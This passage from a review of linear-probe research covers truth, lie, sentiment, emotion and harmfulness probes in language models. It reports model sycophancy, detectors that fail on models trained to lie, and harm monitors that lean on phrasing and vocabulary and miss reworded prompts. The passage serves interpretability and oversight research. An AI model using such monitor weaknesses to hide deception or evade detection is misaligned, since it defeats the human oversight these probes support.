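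The sixth dataset covers sycophantic lying. Ying and colleagues first asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics and recorded its answers. Then they asked again, adding a note in which the user claimed relevant expertise and named a preferred answer. They counted it as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer for the user's. For comparison, they kept the question and the user's claimed expertise the same but had the user prefer the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't identify the lie by detecting agreement alone.

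The seventh dataset, expectation-inverted, puts ordinary true and false statements after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." In most truth datasets, the user expects true statements, so a probe could score well by detecting whether the model is doing what the user expects. Here the user expects falsehoods, and Ying and colleagues count the true statements as lies. With these labels, a probe that detects literal truth should have an AUROC near 0, and one that detects whether the model is doing what the user expects should have an AUROC near 1.

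Probes tested on the same dataset they were trained on had an AUROC above 0.95. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. But on the two kinds of lying, the AUROC of these probes fell to about 0.55. For the expectation-inverted data, a value so close to 0.5 suggests that the probes detect a mixture of literal truth and expectation, or neither.

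In the other direction, a probe trained on expectation-inverted data had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. Most of this reversal probably comes from the labels. The probe had learned to score false statements higher, and it partly continued to do so where true statements were the honest ones. If it had tracked only literal truth, its AUROC would have been close to 0.

The sycophancy result has two possible explanations. Ying and colleagues treat the switched answer as one the model still believes is false. But a self-described professor of physics may have persuaded the model that the new answer is more likely to be right, and a truth probe would then be correct to give that answer a high score. The model switched only 8.5% of the time, and less often when it was more confident, which would fit either explanation. The results were similar when the data were restricted to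 questions the model had originally answered correctly, or with a probability above 0.5, but neither filter rules out persuasion.

### Truth or obedience?

Ying and colleagues' joint probe, trained on all seven datasets and three earlier tests of deception, did about as well on each as the best single-domain probe, but it isn't clear that its direction represents truth. The probe has to score true statements as honest in most datasets and as lies in the expectation-inverted one. It can't do this by adding a feature for literal truth to one for the dishonest instruction, because every example in the expectation-inverted set has the same instruction. The second feature would shift all their scores equally and leave their order unchanged. The activations must therefore contain something that already combines the statement with its context, such as whether the statement is what the prompt asked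 for.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) later found evidence that many truth and lie probes do respond to obedience. They prompted three models to play 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a party member from Orwell's *1984*, and kept only questions that the default assistant answered correctly and the character answered falsely. Their labels follow literal truth as the default assistant would state it.

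If each answer follows the prompt that produced it, a probe can succeed by detecting only whether the prompt describes a character. So von Klinski and colleagues also placed both answers after the character's prompt, where the true answer is unexpected and disobedient. A separate test directly sets truth against obedience. The model receives a sum such as 7 + 6 and an instruction to answer in square brackets, but the right answer appears in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones.

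The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B, the model that Ying and colleagues also used. Apart from the last row, the probes replicate earlier work.

| Training data | Each answer with its own prompt | Both answers with the character's prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements as plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
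| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Chat-format statements plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its training data includes the city and translation statements from the second row, adds chemical symbols as a topic, and includes yes/no questions where the prompt tells the model to answer incorrectly. The labels still follow the facts, so in these examples the true answer goes against the prompt. Without such examples, a probe can classify all its training data correctly by using obedience as a sign of truth.

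A perfect score in the last column is not very surprising, since the probe's training data were designed to separate truth from obedience. The 0.976 is better evidence, because none of the training examples involved a character with false beliefs. But it doesn't show that obedience was the only problem. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect in three separate tests, where truth conflicted with obedience, likely wording or a character's private belief. But its AUROC was 0.171 when both answers came after the character's prompt. Something else must have caused this failure, and von Klinski and colleagues don't know what.

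For the same model, one team fitted a direction that classifies a true statement as a lie when the user asked for falsehoods, while another team fitted one that still classifies it as true. The activations apparently support both classifications, and the training labels determine which one a probe learns.

### Erasing truth directions and steering with them

Probes can transfer well between domains even if each domain also has truth directions of its own. To look for such directions, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated this to get several general directions at right angles to one another. The first probe's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical claims to 100% on insider trading. They then removed the general directions, along with others shared by groups of domains, and trained probes on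 single domains. These probes were accurate on their own domain but close to chance on most others.

Ying and colleagues then erased all the information a linear probe could use to detect one kind of truth, and trained new probes on the altered activations. Probes for the erased kind performed at chance, while probes for the other kinds remained almost perfect on their own data. Some of these probes still worked on several other domains but failed completely on the rest. When they fitted a simple model of shared directions to all the results, it relied most on directions shared by three to six domains.

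The experiments make it unlikely that a single direction carries everything linear probes can learn about truth, but it is harder to show that the remaining directions are about truth. Gemini wrote both the true claims and their false versions, so a probe trained on definitions, for example, might detect a habit in how Gemini falsifies definitions. That habit would be just as specific to the domain as a truth direction would be. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the generated datasets may contain such cues.

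Steering can test whether the model uses the directions, which is the second of Levinstein and Herrmann's conditions. Ying and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama on 1,024 factual questions, each paired with its correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering with directions specific to one domain raised the log ratio of the two answers' probabilities by 0.05 on average, and steering with the general direction lowered it by 0.07.

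These effects are small, multiplying the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 1.05 and 0.93. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the test consisted of facts and many of the specific directions came from datasets of facts. The direction specific to sycophancy did more harm than the general one. If, as Ying and colleagues suggest, the general direction is just a sum of specific ones and the model uses only those, the general direction could still be useful for monitoring, but it would not represent truth in Levinstein and Herrmann's sense.

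### Statements that take several steps to judge

All five kinds of claim in Ying and colleagues' datasets are fairly easy to judge. Poulis and colleagues kept the subject fixed and made the judgement harder. Their easiest task uses sentences such as "The city of Boston is in the United States." Of the next two tasks, one adds a negation and the other joins two of these facts with "and". The harder tasks require counting, for example to judge whether exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. A parallel series uses equations with one, two or three arithmetic operations.

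A probe trained on single facts about cities transferred well to negated and joined facts, but much worse to counting. Training on harder examples didn't solve the problem. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of about 0.6 on lists of five, and one trained on equations with two operations had an AUROC of about 0.65 on equations with three.

This failure differs from those caused by a misleading prompt, because even a probe trained on lists of five cities scored only about 0.75 on other lists of five. Probes trained and tested on lists of two scored close to 1. Scores dropped once the lists had three cities and changed little with a fourth and fifth. With two cities the model can often avoid counting, since "exactly two" means that both are in the country.

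Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are mostly limited to statements the model can evaluate by recalling facts. But a small model may be unable to determine whether a statement about five cities is true by the time it reaches the final full stop, which would leave no truth value for a probe to detect. Comparing the probe's outputs with the model's answers to the same questions would help separate these explanations, but Poulis and colleagues leave this to future work.

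Bao and colleagues report wider transfer, partly because their standard is lenient. For Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple statements had an AUROC above 0.5 on statements joined by "and" or "or", though they did worse on "or" than on "and" for three of the six topics. The probes also transferred to exam questions and trivia. They ranked answers to the exam questions better than probes trained on those questions did. One possible reason is that the model hasn't learned many of the exam answers, so the labels are a poor guide to what it represents as true.

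Bao and colleagues tested a practical use of a probe by filtering the model's answers to trivia questions. They sampled 20 answers to each question and kept those that the probe classified as true. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and accuracy rose from 55.3% among all answers to 64.1% among those accepted. These figures imply that the probe kept about 93% of the correct answers and about 65% of the wrong ones. Such a filter helps, but users could not rely on an answer just because it passed.

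### One direction, many directions or a spectrum

The strongest evidence for a single direction comes from plain factual statements. In *Social Priors* (2026), a direction fitted to statements about cities and Spanish translations, along with their negations, had a median AUROC of 0.96 on held-out statements across 15 versions of a Qwen model. But at a threshold that classified 1% of the false statements as true, it identified only half of the true ones.

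There is also a plausible reason for a general truth direction to form. Ravfogel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, note that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, so a model can predict text better by tracking whether the text so far has been true. In a small artificial setting, their networks first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false linearly. A feature that forms this way would help the model predict what kind of statement comes next, so a prompt to play a flat-earther might well affect it.

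A single truth direction can't easily account for the erasure experiments, or for the narrow probes that Azizian and colleagues found when they compared question-answering tasks. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) further supports the view that there are many. It fits a separate truth axis for each category of fact in 14 small models and compares the arrangement of these axes across models. All 91 pairs of models agreed to some extent, with an average agreement of 0.80 after correction for measurement error. The arrangement was absent from the embedding layer, where the model has only looked up each token's initial vector, so word choice alone doesn't explain it. Truth axes can evidently differ by category and still be related to one another similarly across models.

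Ying and colleagues propose a spectrum of directions, some of which apply to every domain, some to several and some to only one. Their proposal fits the evidence best, but it is also the easiest of the three to reconcile with any result, because a fairly general direction would explain why a probe transfers and a narrow one would explain why it fails. The proposal would be more informative if it predicted which kinds of falsehood lie far from the others before anyone had collected labels for them, which the Mahalanobis cosine cannot do.

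Good results on many known kinds of falsehood are therefore limited evidence that a probe will work on a new kind. In *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), lie detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the models to lie. The researchers then trained 13 models to lie and checked their written reasoning for signs that they believed the opposite of what they said. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models.

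## Sentiment and valence probes

Sentiment is the positive or negative attitude that a text expresses, and valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is. Of the properties that researchers have probed at length, these two are the closest to "good or bad for someone", so probes for them are the nearest precedent for a preference probe. Neither is a preference, however, because a model can recognise that a film review is positive without being any more likely to choose one task over another.

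### From template reviews to real ones

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small, early models. They wrote film reviews from a template with slots for an adjective and a verb, and filled both slots with either positive words ("incredible", "enjoyed") or negative ones ("horrible", "hated"). They then used five methods to fit directions to the activations at the adjective. The methods mostly gave similar directions. In GPT-2's first layer, the directions from logistic regression and difference of means had a cosine similarity of 0.99.

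To find out whether the model uses such a direction, they applied patching, the method of copying activations between runs that Marks and Tegmark used on true and false statements. Here the two runs are on a positive and a negative text of the same length, and directional patching copies only the position along one direction. If d is a direction of length 1, x is an activation in the current run and x′ is the matching activation from the other text, the patched activation is

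x + (x′·d − x·d)d

The patch leaves the components of the activation orthogonal to d unchanged. If the model relies on d for sentiment, the patch should flip its classification between positive and negative.

The template test used adjectives that were not used in fitting. The harder test used 460 pairs of phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of real film reviews with human labels. It included only phrases that the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model already classified correctly. The table shows the share of that model's classifications that each direction flipped at the best-performing layer.

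| Method of finding the direction | Template reviews | Real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 100% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Difference of means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Difference between two automatically found clusters | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| First principal component | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random direction | 0% | 0.6% |

Distributed alignment search has an advantage here because it trains the direction to change the model's answer when patched, which is what the test measures. The other methods only use the difference between positive and negative adjectives. But even the best direction lost almost half its effect on more natural wording, though the subject was still films.

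Flip rates somewhat overstate the loss, because an answer flips only if the patch moves the model past the point where the two answers are equally likely. The average effect of the logistic-regression direction on the gap between the two answers fell from 71.1% to 30.8%, a smaller drop than the one in the table. A direction could also rank real reviews correctly while carrying too little of the signal to flip the model's answer.

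Tigges and colleagues found that sentiment directions transferred best to real reviews when fitted and patched near the middle of the model. Their tentative explanation is that the model forms abstract concepts in its middle layers. Their tests of negation fit this idea. In phrases like "You never fail", GPT-2's activation at "fail" starts on the negative side and moves to the positive side over later layers. An early direction therefore mostly reflects the word itself, which is enough for a template whose adjective determines the sentiment but not for a review whose sentiment depends on a whole sentence. In the last layers, activations may be more closely tied to the next word the model is about to produce, and the next words differed between the templates and the real reviews.

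The model also stores much of the sentiment at tokens other than the emotional words. In a larger Pythia model, removing the sentiment direction from every token at every layer cut accuracy on real reviews from 100% to 62% (chance is 50%). Removing it only at the commas cut accuracy by 18 points, almost half the full drop. The model seems to store the sentiment of a clause at the punctuation that ends it, much as truth probes tend to work best at the final full stop.

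Tigges and colleagues raise the possibility that their direction is only the largest common part of several more specific sentiment directions.

### What a shared sentiment direction leaves out

Three years later, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, measured how large that common part is. They had GPT-4o describe 221 events, each with a good and a bad outcome. In one event, a restaurant changes the time of a reservation and either explains the change well or causes confusion. GPT-4o described both outcomes in four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and for four audiences (specialists, the general public, children and peers), which gave 3,536 texts. Subtracting the negative version's activation from the matching positive version's removes most of what the event and the tone contribute on their own.

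Du and colleagues averaged these differences over 155 events to get a shared direction B for each of three models, a Llama, a Mistral and a Gemma with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On 33 other events, the average difference across tones or across audiences had a cosine similarity with B of 0.953 to 0.975. But B accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of a typical single difference.

Both results can be true because averaging cancels whatever the differences don't share. Each difference can be written as cB + r, where the remainder r is perpendicular to B. Suppose that c is always 1 and that r has a squared length of 4 but points in an unrelated direction each time. The component along B then accounts for one fifth of each difference's squared length, and the cosine between a single difference and B is 1/√5 ≈ 0.447. The average of 132 differences (33 events in four tones) still has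 a component of 1 along B, but the squared length of its remainder shrinks to 4/132 ≈ 0.03, which raises the cosine to 1/√1.03 ≈ 0.985. The measured values are slightly lower, as expected if the remainders for the same event are partly alike.

A probe along B measures c but not the remainder r. It can still work as a classifier, because it ranks the good version of an event above the bad one whenever c is positive. But Du and colleagues could identify a text's tone and audience from r more often than with shuffled labels, so the change from bad to good takes a somewhat different form in a formal notice than in a casual message. When they steered the Llama model with tone directions at right angles to B, the tone of its sentences changed as intended, and 150 of 152 outputs kept the requested good or bad outcome.

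The remainder must also contain details specific to each event, such as the difference between a short wait and a long one. If how a model values an outcome depends on such details, a score along B will capture only part of that value. The test also covered new events but no new tones or audiences, because B was built from all eight. GPT-4o wrote every text, so the cosine of 0.95 or more is evidence of transfer within one style of generated text.

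### An axis for both "good" and "true"

A valence direction would be more useful for studying preferences if it also affected the model's judgements about what to support or choose. Lu, Song and Wang (2025) derived an axis from such judgements in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*. They asked a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model whether it supported or opposed each of 175 value statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", covering 40 topics. The axis is the first principal component of the activations at the last token of the prompt, computed from 134 statements on 30 of the topics. At layer 28 of 48, it explained 26.3% of the variance, and positions along it had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's decisions.

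Lu and colleagues then tested the same axis on other tasks. Steering along it made the model classify news headlines as more positive or more negative. It also shifted choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect" but had no significant effect on choices between neutral words such as "apple" and "banana". They also fitted separate axes for the valence of single words and for the truth of statements about alphabetical order, such as "a" coming before "b". Scores along the original axis correlated at 0.96 with those along the word axis and at 0.995 with those along the alphabet axis. Because the original axis seems to cover both what is good and what is true, they named it the valence-assent axis.

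This is real transfer to new material, and steering had similar effects in seven other models. But the correlation of 0.995 is the Mahalanobis cosine of the two axes, so it depends on the test data. If true and false alphabet statements form two tight clusters, nearly any two directions that separate the clusters will give scores that correlate at close to 1. The high correlation therefore doesn't show that the two axes would agree on other data.

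The tasks all involve value, but they also all require a verdict, which the model prepares at the last token of the prompt. The axis may mainly represent whether the model is about to endorse what it has been shown. Lu and colleagues partly guard against this by changing the answer options from task to task, which rules out a direction for one answer word but not a general direction for endorsement. In smaller models, the axis followed the model's own answers more closely than the correct ones, which also suggests endorsement. A preference probe could pick up the same signal, and would then respond to whether a statement is true as well as to whether an option is attractive.

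Lu and colleagues computed the axis from 30 topics and did not use another 10. They pooled all 40 when measuring the effects of steering, after pilot tests showed similar effects on both groups, so the main results include no separate figure for unfamiliar topics. The model also did not choose between actions or outcomes it could bring about, except arguably in the word pairs.

### Emotion directions and choices between activities

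Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested choices between activities directly in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, with 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the main directions along which activations vary on emotionally neutral text. The first principal component of the resulting 171 directions correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.81.

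Researchers tested the emotion directions on several kinds of new text. In one test, a user reported taking a painkiller, and the researchers varied only the dose. As the dose rose from safe to dangerous, activations moved along the direction for "terrified", mostly in later layers.

To test preferences, they wrote 64 activities in eight categories, ranging from helpful and engaging to aversive and unsafe. They asked the model which activity it would prefer in every possible pair, presenting each pair in both orders, and used the answers to compute an Elo rating for each activity, as in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" was rated 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. They then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and recorded the activations at the words describing it. Activations along the "blissful" direction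 had a correlation of 0.71 with the ratings, and those along the "hostile" direction −0.74.

The steering experiment gives stronger evidence of a link to choice. Adding "blissful" to the activations of half the activities raised their ratings by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time against another would then be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering had a correlation of 0.85 with how well the emotion had predicted the ratings before steering.

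None of the directions came from data about choices, so the experiment tests transfer from third-person stories to activities offered to the model, which is a bigger change than a new topic. However, the correlations pool all eight categories of activity, so much of their size could come from the gap between fraud and helpfulness. That gap is little evidence of whether "blissful" would order two harmless tasks correctly. Other evidence from Anthropic is less favourable. In task-preference tests reported in one of its system cards, emotion-probe activity on preferred tasks correlated with arousal, the intensity of an emotion, at 0.35 to 0.43 across models, and with valence at −0.14 to 0.22. Anthropic concluded that the probes were tracking engagement more than positive feeling.

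### Vocabulary, source texts and languages

A probe may also succeed on new topics without relying on an emotion concept. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the story method with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. He averaged the vectors of all the words in each story, so word order and context played no role. The stories covered 12 emotions without naming them. On topics left out of fitting, the averaged vectors separated each emotion from the others with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88, because stories about grief share vocabulary even if the word "grief" never appears.

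Barenholtz notes that averaged word vectors can't account for the painkiller test or the steering results, so these are better evidence about the model than transfer across topics. The correlation with Elo ratings is more open to the word-vector objection, because word vectors might also place "defraud" near hostile words and "trusted" near pleasant ones. A word-vector baseline would show how much of the 0.71 correlation goes beyond wording. Choosing suitable training text can reduce the problem. In *Whether, Not Which* (2026), probes trained on emotional vignettes without emotion keywords transferred better to keyword-rich text than probes trained on keyword-rich text did to the vignettes.

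*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the method in two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with stories written by each. The first principal component again matched human valence ratings, with peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83. But the direction that best matched valence changed from layer to layer and depended on which model had written the stories. In *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026), the valence axis also varied with the language of the stories. The English and Spanish axes had a similarity of 0.47, and the English and French axes only 0.16.

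Even within English, a valence direction built from emotions may not match a sentiment direction. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, built a valence direction for each of two small Qwen models by subtracting the average of four negative emotions from that of four positive ones. Its cosine similarity with directions fitted on the sentiment of tweets or film reviews was only 0.04 to 0.23. A single component accounted for more than 99% of the variance in neutral text, and removing it raised the similarity to between 0.55 and 0.72. They then removed all the emotion directions from the activations. On tweets, this reduced the two models' accuracy by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than random removals of the same size did. On film reviews, the extra loss was about 0.6 points for each model and was not statistically significant after correction for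 multiple tests.

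## Harmfulness probes and the surface cues they learn

Harmful requests are among the tasks that assistant models favour least, so a preference probe could predict many choices just by recognising harm. Researchers have trained many probes specifically to recognise harm, and some respond mainly to alarming words or to how a request is phrased. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that the probes mostly learn such surface patterns.

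### Near-perfect probes that miss new harmful prompts

Wang and colleagues tested seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained probes on the last layer's activation at the last token, using support vector machines, another common way to fit a boundary between two classes. Each training set combined at most 500 prompts from one harmless dataset with at most 500 from one harmful dataset. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two datasets.

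They then tested the probes on new datasets. Each probe had been trained on harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of instructions, and harmful prompts from either ForbiddenQuestions or BeaverTailsEval. The new harmful prompts came from two widely used collections, HarmBench and AdvBench. The probes flagged between 0.0% (on HarmBench) and 43.4% (on AdvBench) of these prompts as harmful. They correctly classified 79% to 95% of the prompts in Dolly, a new harmless dataset, as harmless.

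Probing a different layer didn't help much. In three of the models, first-layer probes, which read activations after very little processing, were 94% to 98% accurate in distribution but flagged only 23% to 33% of AdvBench. Middle-layer probes flagged 32% to 46%. Results were similar for base models and their instruction-tuned versions.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether each prompt was harmful, the models correctly classified 96.5% to 99.8% of HarmBench and AdvBench prompts and at least 99.8% of harmless ones. The probes therefore missed a distinction that the models could make when asked, although asking may cause a model to compute a judgement that it would not otherwise make.

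### What a single threshold can show

HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so a probe's accuracy on them is the share of prompts it scores above a fixed threshold. A low share can mean that the probe doesn't reliably score harmful prompts above harmless ones, or that the threshold is wrong for the new data.

Dolly narrows the possibilities slightly. Let t be the share of harmful prompts flagged and f the share of harmless prompts flagged. Every flagged harmful prompt scores above every unflagged harmless one, so at least t(1 − f) of the pairs are in the right order. Every flagged harmless prompt scores above every unflagged harmful one, so at least f(1 − t) are in the wrong order. The order of the other pairs is unknown, which gives

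t(1 − f) ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − f(1 − t)

For the best AdvBench result, the true positive rate is 0.434 and the false positive rate is 0.16, so the AUROC could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.91. For the worst HarmBench result, the rates are 0 and 0.102, so the AUROC could be anywhere from 0 to 0.90. In both cases, the probe could be fairly good at ranking harmful inputs above harmless ones, or it could tend to rank them below.

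However, a misplaced threshold is unlikely to explain all the errors. In 14 of the 28 combinations of model, training set and harmful test set, the probe flagged a smaller share of the harmful prompts than of Dolly's harmless ones. A probe that still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones would normally flag a larger share of the harmful prompts at any threshold, so ranking probably failed in many of these cases.

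The training data may explain this failure. Alpaca consists of instructions such as "Give three tips for staying healthy", while ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, so a probe could separate the two almost perfectly by detecting whether a prompt is a question. Such a probe would miss most of AdvBench, which consists of instructions, and flag some of Dolly, which includes questions such as "What is the difference between hardwood and softwood?" Consistent with this, probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged at most 15.2% of AdvBench, compared with up to 43.4% for those trained on BeaverTailsEval. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, much of the failure comes from how they paired the datasets.

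### Cleaned and paraphrased prompts

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short phrases, on the same pairs of datasets. Their accuracy on held-out prompts from the same pair ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. A probe can therefore do well on this test without detecting harm, but the comparison can't show whether a particular probe does detect it.

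In the next experiment, GPT-4o replaced the harmful words in harmful prompts with harmless ones while preserving grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts and on harmless ones from Alpaca or Dolly correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the rewritten prompts as harmless.

GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts. On AdvBench and HarmBench, the probes correctly classified 83–100% of the paraphrased prompts as harmless, up from 20–37% before paraphrasing. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes depend on "instructional patterns", the typical phrasing of prompts in harmful datasets.

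These results show that phrasing strongly influences the probes' scores, but they don't show that harm has no influence. In the earlier worked example, v and t were equal throughout training, and the fitted probe gave them equal weight. If v now stands for harm and t for phrasing, both are 1 for a harmful training prompt and −1 for a harmless one. A cleaned prompt has v = −1 and t = 1, so its score is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0, which is on the threshold. Even a probe that weighted harm and phrasing equally would therefore misclassify many cleaned prompts. The real probes flagged 63% to 92% of them, so phrasing probably had more weight than harm. The original prompts could still have scored well above the cleaned ones, but we can't tell because Wang and colleagues report only how many prompts crossed the threshold.

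The cleaning may also have been incomplete. GPT-4o had instructions to use words that sounded or looked like the originals, which gave "lauder clothes" as a replacement for "launder money". A model might well treat "lauder" as a misspelling of "launder" and represent some of the original meaning. The paraphrasing experiment also left out harmful prompts. If harmful prompts had kept their high scores after the same kind of paraphrase, the probes would have been detecting harm as well as phrasing.

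Wang and colleagues also tested the probes on the harmless prompts in XSTest, which use alarming words in innocent ways, such as "How to kill a Python process". The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these prompts as harmful, which is good evidence that the probes rely on trigger words.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Probes trained on more varied data do better on new harmful prompts. Besides the AUROC drop described earlier, Fomin reports how many prompts the probes caught in each left-out dataset. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) reports a similar test on 13 datasets, with separate AUROCs for HarmBench and AdvBench measured without the classification instruction that is the paper's main subject. The table compares the results for Llama-3.1-8B, which all three studies tested.

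| Study and training data | Measure | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions | Share flagged | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Wang and colleagues, Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval | Share flagged | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Fomin, all datasets but the one tested | Share flagged | 42.8% | 90.8% |
| David and Fomin, all datasets but the one tested | AUROC | 0.809 | 0.983 |
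| David and Fomin, all datasets but the one tested | Share caught at 1% false alarms | 24.2% | 77.7% |

On the two other models that David and Fomin tested, a Qwen and a Gemma, the probes had AUROCs of 0.891 and 0.851 on HarmBench and about 0.98 on AdvBench. These are all far above chance, so a probe trained on varied data can still rank most unfamiliar harmful prompts above harmless ones. But good ranking didn't guarantee good detection, since the Gemma probe had an AUROC of 0.980 on AdvBench and caught only 21% of the AdvBench prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

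Besides using a different measure, Wang and colleagues trained on two datasets at a time, compared with 12 or more in the leave-one-out tests, and used a different type of classifier. They also kept both HarmBench and AdvBench out of training. A leave-one-out test removes only one of them, so the probe still trains on the other, which is similar. When Fomin left out both, the share of HarmBench and AdvBench prompts that the probe caught fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Neither of the other two studies reports AUROC with both left out, so the figures in the table may be too optimistic for a new kind of harmful request.

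The harmless prompts in David and Fomin's comparison may also have been fairly easy to distinguish from harmful ones. They came largely from ordinary chat and instruction datasets, where few requests sound dangerous. A probe that only detected alarming words could still rank most AdvBench prompts above them. The high AUROC values therefore show that a probe can rank prompts well on a new dataset, but not that it has learned to detect harm.

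The best threshold also varies widely between datasets. Fomin found that it ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across left-out datasets. AUROC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994 on the datasets that contained both classes, so the probe also ranked examples poorly on some of them. At a 3% false-alarm rate, Llama Guard, a dedicated text classifier, caught 97.4% of HarmBench and AdvBench prompts, while the probe caught 63.9%. Llama Guard was less successful on other attacks, including instructions hidden in emails and documents.

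Fomin also used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that depend on a particular dataset. This separate network represents an activation as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Of the 50 features with the largest weights in a Llama probe, 28% lost more than half their weight when at least one dataset was left out of training. But removing these features changed the average AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried similar information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that they cause the gap.

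Removing the directions that best identified the source dataset didn't help either. It lowered accuracy on left-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect. The directions that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that help detect malicious prompts, which makes it hard to remove only the information about the dataset.

### Probes compared with classifiers that see only the text

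Harder harmless prompts better test whether a probe relies on more than surface cues, especially if a text-only classifier is tested on the same prompts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports one such comparison, using probes trained for four base models on XSTest, which pairs its harmless prompts with harmful ones that contain the same alarming words. On types of prompt missing from their training data, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier, which counted short sequences of characters.

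The same probes did worse on OR-Bench, where they told harmful prompts from harmless ones that sound harmful with an AUROC of 0.669 to 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text-only classifier. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the harmful prompts, 29% to 42% of the harmless ones that sound harmful, and no more than 3% of ordinary instructions. A threshold chosen to catch 90% of harmful XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of harmful OR-Bench prompts. Training on prompts that share alarming words seems to teach a probe more than vocabulary, but some of what it learns is specific to how those prompts were constructed.

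Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, used a stronger comparison. They trained linear probes for 15 models on activations at the end of the user's instruction, using 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts. They also trained two baselines on the same prompts. One was a word-frequency classifier, and the other, the text-encoder baseline, was the same kind of classifier fitted on the output of a separate text-embedding model. The test set contained 2,248 prompts reworded so that their surface cues suggested the wrong class. One harmless prompt, for instance, asks for synonyms for "happy" that the user can "murder" in an essay.

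On ordinary held-out prompts, activation-based classifiers had an AUROC of at least 0.998. On the reworded prompts, the median AUROC was 0.809 for the linear probe, 0.794 for the text-encoder baseline and 0.75 for the word-frequency classifier. The probe was clearly better than the text-encoder baseline for only three of the 15 models, so the language model's activations added little to what a much smaller text encoder could provide. This doesn't show that the probe only detects keywords, because text embeddings also represent some of a sentence's meaning.

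Mishra and colleagues set the probe's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts with alarming words as the model itself refused. At that threshold, the share of harmful prompts the probe caught was 47 percentage points higher than the share the model refused. A small neural network trained on text embeddings improved on the model by only 3 points. But the probe also flagged 59% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, while the model refused 4%. The probe's training data had contained many harmless prompts that sound dangerous, which probably taught it to ignore alarming words but apparently not the style of a jailbreak.

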